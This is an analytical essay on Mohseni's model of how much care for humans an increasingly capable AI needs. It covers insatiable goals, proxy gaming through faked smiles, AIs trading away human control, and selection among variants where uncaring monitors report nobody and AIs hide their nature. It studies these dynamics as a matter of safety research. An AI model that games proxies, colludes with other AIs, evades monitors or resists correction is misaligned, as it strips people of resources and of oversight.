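The required care depends on the units of the two payoffs, so a value of 0.96 does not mean that an AI has to be "96% aligned". Suppose an AI makes paperclips and *k* is 1,000 when it counts them singly. If it counts them in boxes of 100, *k* is 10 and the required care drops from 0.996 to 0.73. The AI behaves identically in both cases, and its own α changes in the same way as the requirement, so an AI that just meets the requirement in single paperclips also just meets it in boxes.

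In any fixed units, though, the required care still approaches 1 as *k* grows, provided that *m* does not keep pace. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it, without limit, relative to what humans would gain from that unit at the share that restores their old level. The premise includes the familiar point that almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, but it also assumes that their value to the AI keeps rising with capability.

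The premise can fail in several ways. If human productivity grows in step with *k*, so does *m*, and the required care stays at 0.73. If the AI values its output only as a fraction of the most it could produce, capability cancels out and the required care stays at 0.21. If the AI's goal is satiable and 90% of the resources fully satisfy it, the AI loses nothing by leaving humans the other 10%, so any positive care is enough.

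Diminishing returns alone do not make a goal satiable in this sense. If the AI's output levels off as its share grows, in the same way as the human payoff does, the required care at a capability of 1,000 is 0.25 instead of 0.996. But it rises to 0.997 at a capability of one million.

Mohseni's parameter sweep shows that the case for nearly perfect care depends on the AI having insatiable goals, though some care is necessary without them. 42% of the parameter combinations require a care level of at least 0.9 if the value of the AI's output grows with its capability, and none do if it doesn't. For a highly independent AI with strong bargaining power and humans who would lose a lot in a conflict, the median requirement is 0.984 if the value grows and 0.511 if it doesn't.

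### Whether sparing humans is cheap enough

These requirements can seem far too high, because supporting people would take such a small share of a very powerful AI's resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that left Earth that light and captured the rest would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy.

Mohseni counts Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, among the writers who had already reached his conclusion informally. People on this side of the dispute argue that an AI wouldn't have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few resources. An AI that gains nothing from human survival does slightly better by taking the last of the sunlight as well. In the model, an AI with zero care for humans fails the requirement at every positive *k*.

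The formula also shows that the size of the solar system does not by itself ensure that an AI that cares somewhat about humans will leave them enough. If the AI's resources grow two-billion-fold, the share humans need becomes two billion times smaller. But if the AI's output grows in proportion to its resources, each percentage point of the total also becomes worth two billion times more to it. Both *k* and *m* rise by the same factor, so the required care does not change. A larger world lowers the required care only if the AI's output grows more slowly than its resources.

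The argument that an AI would spare humans because doing so takes few of its resources therefore needs the AI's goal to be satiable, or at least to have strongly diminishing returns. Sceptics doubt that developers would settle for such an AI, since one that stopped early would earn less than one that kept going, and developers would build the second kind next. They add that an AI with many goals needs only one open-ended goal to have a use for more energy. This makes it plausible that an advanced AI would always want a little more, but it does not establish that the value of a little more grows without bound, which the limit of 1 requires.

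Others deny that the AI's care would be zero. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us* calls it a common intuition that an AI will care about people at least a tiny bit, enough to leave them alone. Human behavior offers some support for this, since people spend well over a millionth of their resources on weaker creatures that can do nothing for them, and nobody designed people to do so. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for treating people well might develop a similar trait, although one species is weak evidence about very different minds.

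A tiny bit of care may not be enough. Some horses survived the arrival of tractors because people like horses. *But why would the AI kill us* points out that to keep humans for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having them around *more* than whatever else it could build from the same material. This resembles the comparison in Mohseni's formula, in which an AI with a care of 0.9 can still give people nothing.

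However, that result depends on the mathematical form of the care. Suppose the AI values the logarithm of its own output, with weight 1 − α, and the logarithm of the human share, with weight α. It then prefers to give humans a share of exactly α, however capable it is. If α is one millionth, people get a millionth of the available resources. A millionth of the Earth's resources would be a disaster, but a millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the light that Earth receives. In Mohseni's version, people's welfare competes with the AI's other projects for every unit of resources, whereas here people get a fixed share. Nobody knows which form, if either, training would produce. Even with a fixed share, people would have to survive the period when the AI has only the Earth's resources.

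A third position relies on legal rights rather than care. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports giving AIs the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only paperclips would risk deactivation by stealing them, but with legal rights it could buy or manufacture them openly. Barnett wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that such AIs might even leave people better off overall by taking jobs and trading their labour for property.

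Barnett argues that once AIs no longer gain from dealing with humans, they would also have less reason to harm them. In the discussion below his essay, he points out that hunter-gatherers are weak but almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans. He expects that humans could still secure a comfortable retirement. In Mohseni's terms, he denies that people would fall below their old level when bargaining fails.

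Barnett himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is that people harm wild animals without regarding them as opponents, for example by clearing a forest, because protecting the animals takes resources. He gives three reasons why humans might fare better. Humans can negotiate and keep agreements. They might enhance themselves or upload their minds to computers. And AIs might uphold norms that protect weaker agents, because each AI may one day be weak compared with its successors.

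These reasons differ in strength. Being able to negotiate helps only those who have something to offer or withhold, and humans in this case have neither. Enhancement might give them something to offer. A norm among AIs could work even if humans have no leverage, but like a shared property law, it would fail if AIs could safely exclude humans from it.

Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, expects the opposite. He argues that if AIs don't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to take what people own, and the AIs meant to enforce the rules would have the same motive. Barnett answers that even if AIs extorted concessions from humans, people would be better off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this claim, which holds only if people keep enough of that wealth.

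### Care for a measurable stand-in

So far, the AI has cared about the human payoff itself. In training, it may instead learn to care about a proxy, such as reported satisfaction. Mohseni represents the proxy as ψ times the human payoff plus 1 − ψ times a constant, where ψ is the proxy's fidelity, from 0 to 1. The AI then bargains exactly like one that cares about the true human payoff with a degree of only

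αψ / (1 − α + αψ)

If care (α) is 0.9 and fidelity (ψ) is 0.5, effective care is 0.82. An AI with all the bargaining power needs a care of *k* / (*k* + ψ*m*) to leave humans at their pre-AI level. Reducing fidelity from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the required care as much as a tenfold increase in capability (*k*) does. At *k* = 100, the requirement rises from 0.96 to 0.996.

This is a mild version of the problem because the faulty part of the proxy is a constant, which the AI cannot influence. An AI with a care of 1 and a fidelity of 0.01 would still give people everything, since it can raise the proxy only by raising their real payoff.

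The result changes if the AI can also raise the faulty part of the proxy. Suppose the proxy is half real human payoff and half recorded smiles, and each unit of resources spent on faking smiles adds 10 to the smile score. The first unit given to humans also adds 10 to their payoff, but every later one adds less. The AI therefore spends everything on fake smiles and leaves people with nothing, even though it cares fully about the proxy. How much the AI cares then matters much less than what else can raise the proxy, as in the models of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Kwa and colleagues.

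### Humans who want to be able to correct the AI

The idea that an AI would need few resources to sustain people assumes that they want only resources. They may also want to keep control, meaning the ability to correct the AI. Mohseni gives control a weight of *c* in the human payoff and consumption a weight of 1 − *c*. He assumes that humans with full control correct the AI with probability ρ. He also assumes that the AI's goal is worth at most 1 to it, so this result doesn't require insatiable goals.

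Each unit of control that the AI concedes costs it ρ*g* on average, where *g* is the value of its goal at the agreed share of resources, and adds *c* to the human payoff. By the same reasoning as before, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power leaves people above their old level only if

α ≥ ρ*g* / (ρ*g* + *c*)

With *c* at 0.5 and *g* at 1, the required care is 0.17 if humans correct the AI 10% of the time, 0.5 if they do so half the time, and 0.67 if they always do. More effective oversight requires a more caring AI, because the AI has more to lose by accepting it. The required care never exceeds ρ/(ρ + *c*), however capable the AI is.

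The result assumes that no increase in consumption could make up for losing all control. In the running example, this requires *c* to be above about 0.27. If *c* is 0.2, humans with no control and about a fifth of the resources are already better off than before AI, when they had full control. The result therefore answers Barnett only for people who would refuse a comfortable retirement if it meant losing all control.

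### Selection among AI variants

Even if an AI cares enough about humans today, a variant that cares less may spread instead. Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant leaves humans a share of its resources, and an uncaring one keeps that share for itself. The uncaring variant spreads unless its expected sanction (the chance of detection times the fraction of its resources it then loses) is at least as large as the share the caring variant gives up.

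Suppose caring variants leave humans a share of 0.1. If monitors catch 30% of uncaring variants and take half their resources, the expected sanction is 0.15 and uncaring variants die out. If monitors catch only 15%, the sanction is 0.075 and uncaring variants take over. More generous variants need a larger sanction to survive, so a variant that leaves humans 0.2 would be displaced even at the 30% detection rate.

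The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because an uncaring monitor reports nobody. If the detection rate is 30% when every monitor is caring, uncaring variants still die out as long as they make up less than a third of the population. Above a third, there are too few caring monitors to stop them. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population.

It is a strong assumption that AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. At present, they spread mostly because developers choose to copy them and customers choose to pay for them. Mohseni counts such choices as sanctions and compares them to domestication. Breeders can favour gentle animals for a very long time, provided they can tell which ones are gentle. If highly capable AIs can hide what they are like, developers may end up selecting the ones that hide it best.

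Selection can lower the human share even if every AI cares to some degree. Giving resources to people is then a public good, because it benefits every AI that cares about them, so each prefers that another one gives. Suppose two AIs with a capability of 100 start with half the resources each, and their degrees of care are 0.99 and 0.95. The more caring AI gives humans a share of 0.23, and the other gives nothing because people already have more than it would have provided. The more caring AI therefore grows more slowly, and its share of the total shrinks. Eventually it gives all it has and still cannot keep people at 0.23. Their share falls to 0.064, the level at which the less caring AI starts to contribute, and their payoff ends at 0.47.

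Mohseni proves that the human share falls to the pre-AI requirement or lower whenever at least one AI with resources cares about humans no more than a single AI acting alone would need to. If all the AIs care equally, there is an outcome in which they split the burden and the human share stays constant.

He also simulated a population in which 80% of AIs began with a care of at least 0.99, while capability grew a thousandfold and detection became less reliable. With the mix of variants held fixed, the average human payoff dropped below its pre-AI level three quarters of the way through these changes. With selection, the drop came sooner, at 68% of the way through when selection was slow, 49% when it was medium and 29% when it was fast. The drop came later when detection stayed as reliable as at the start.
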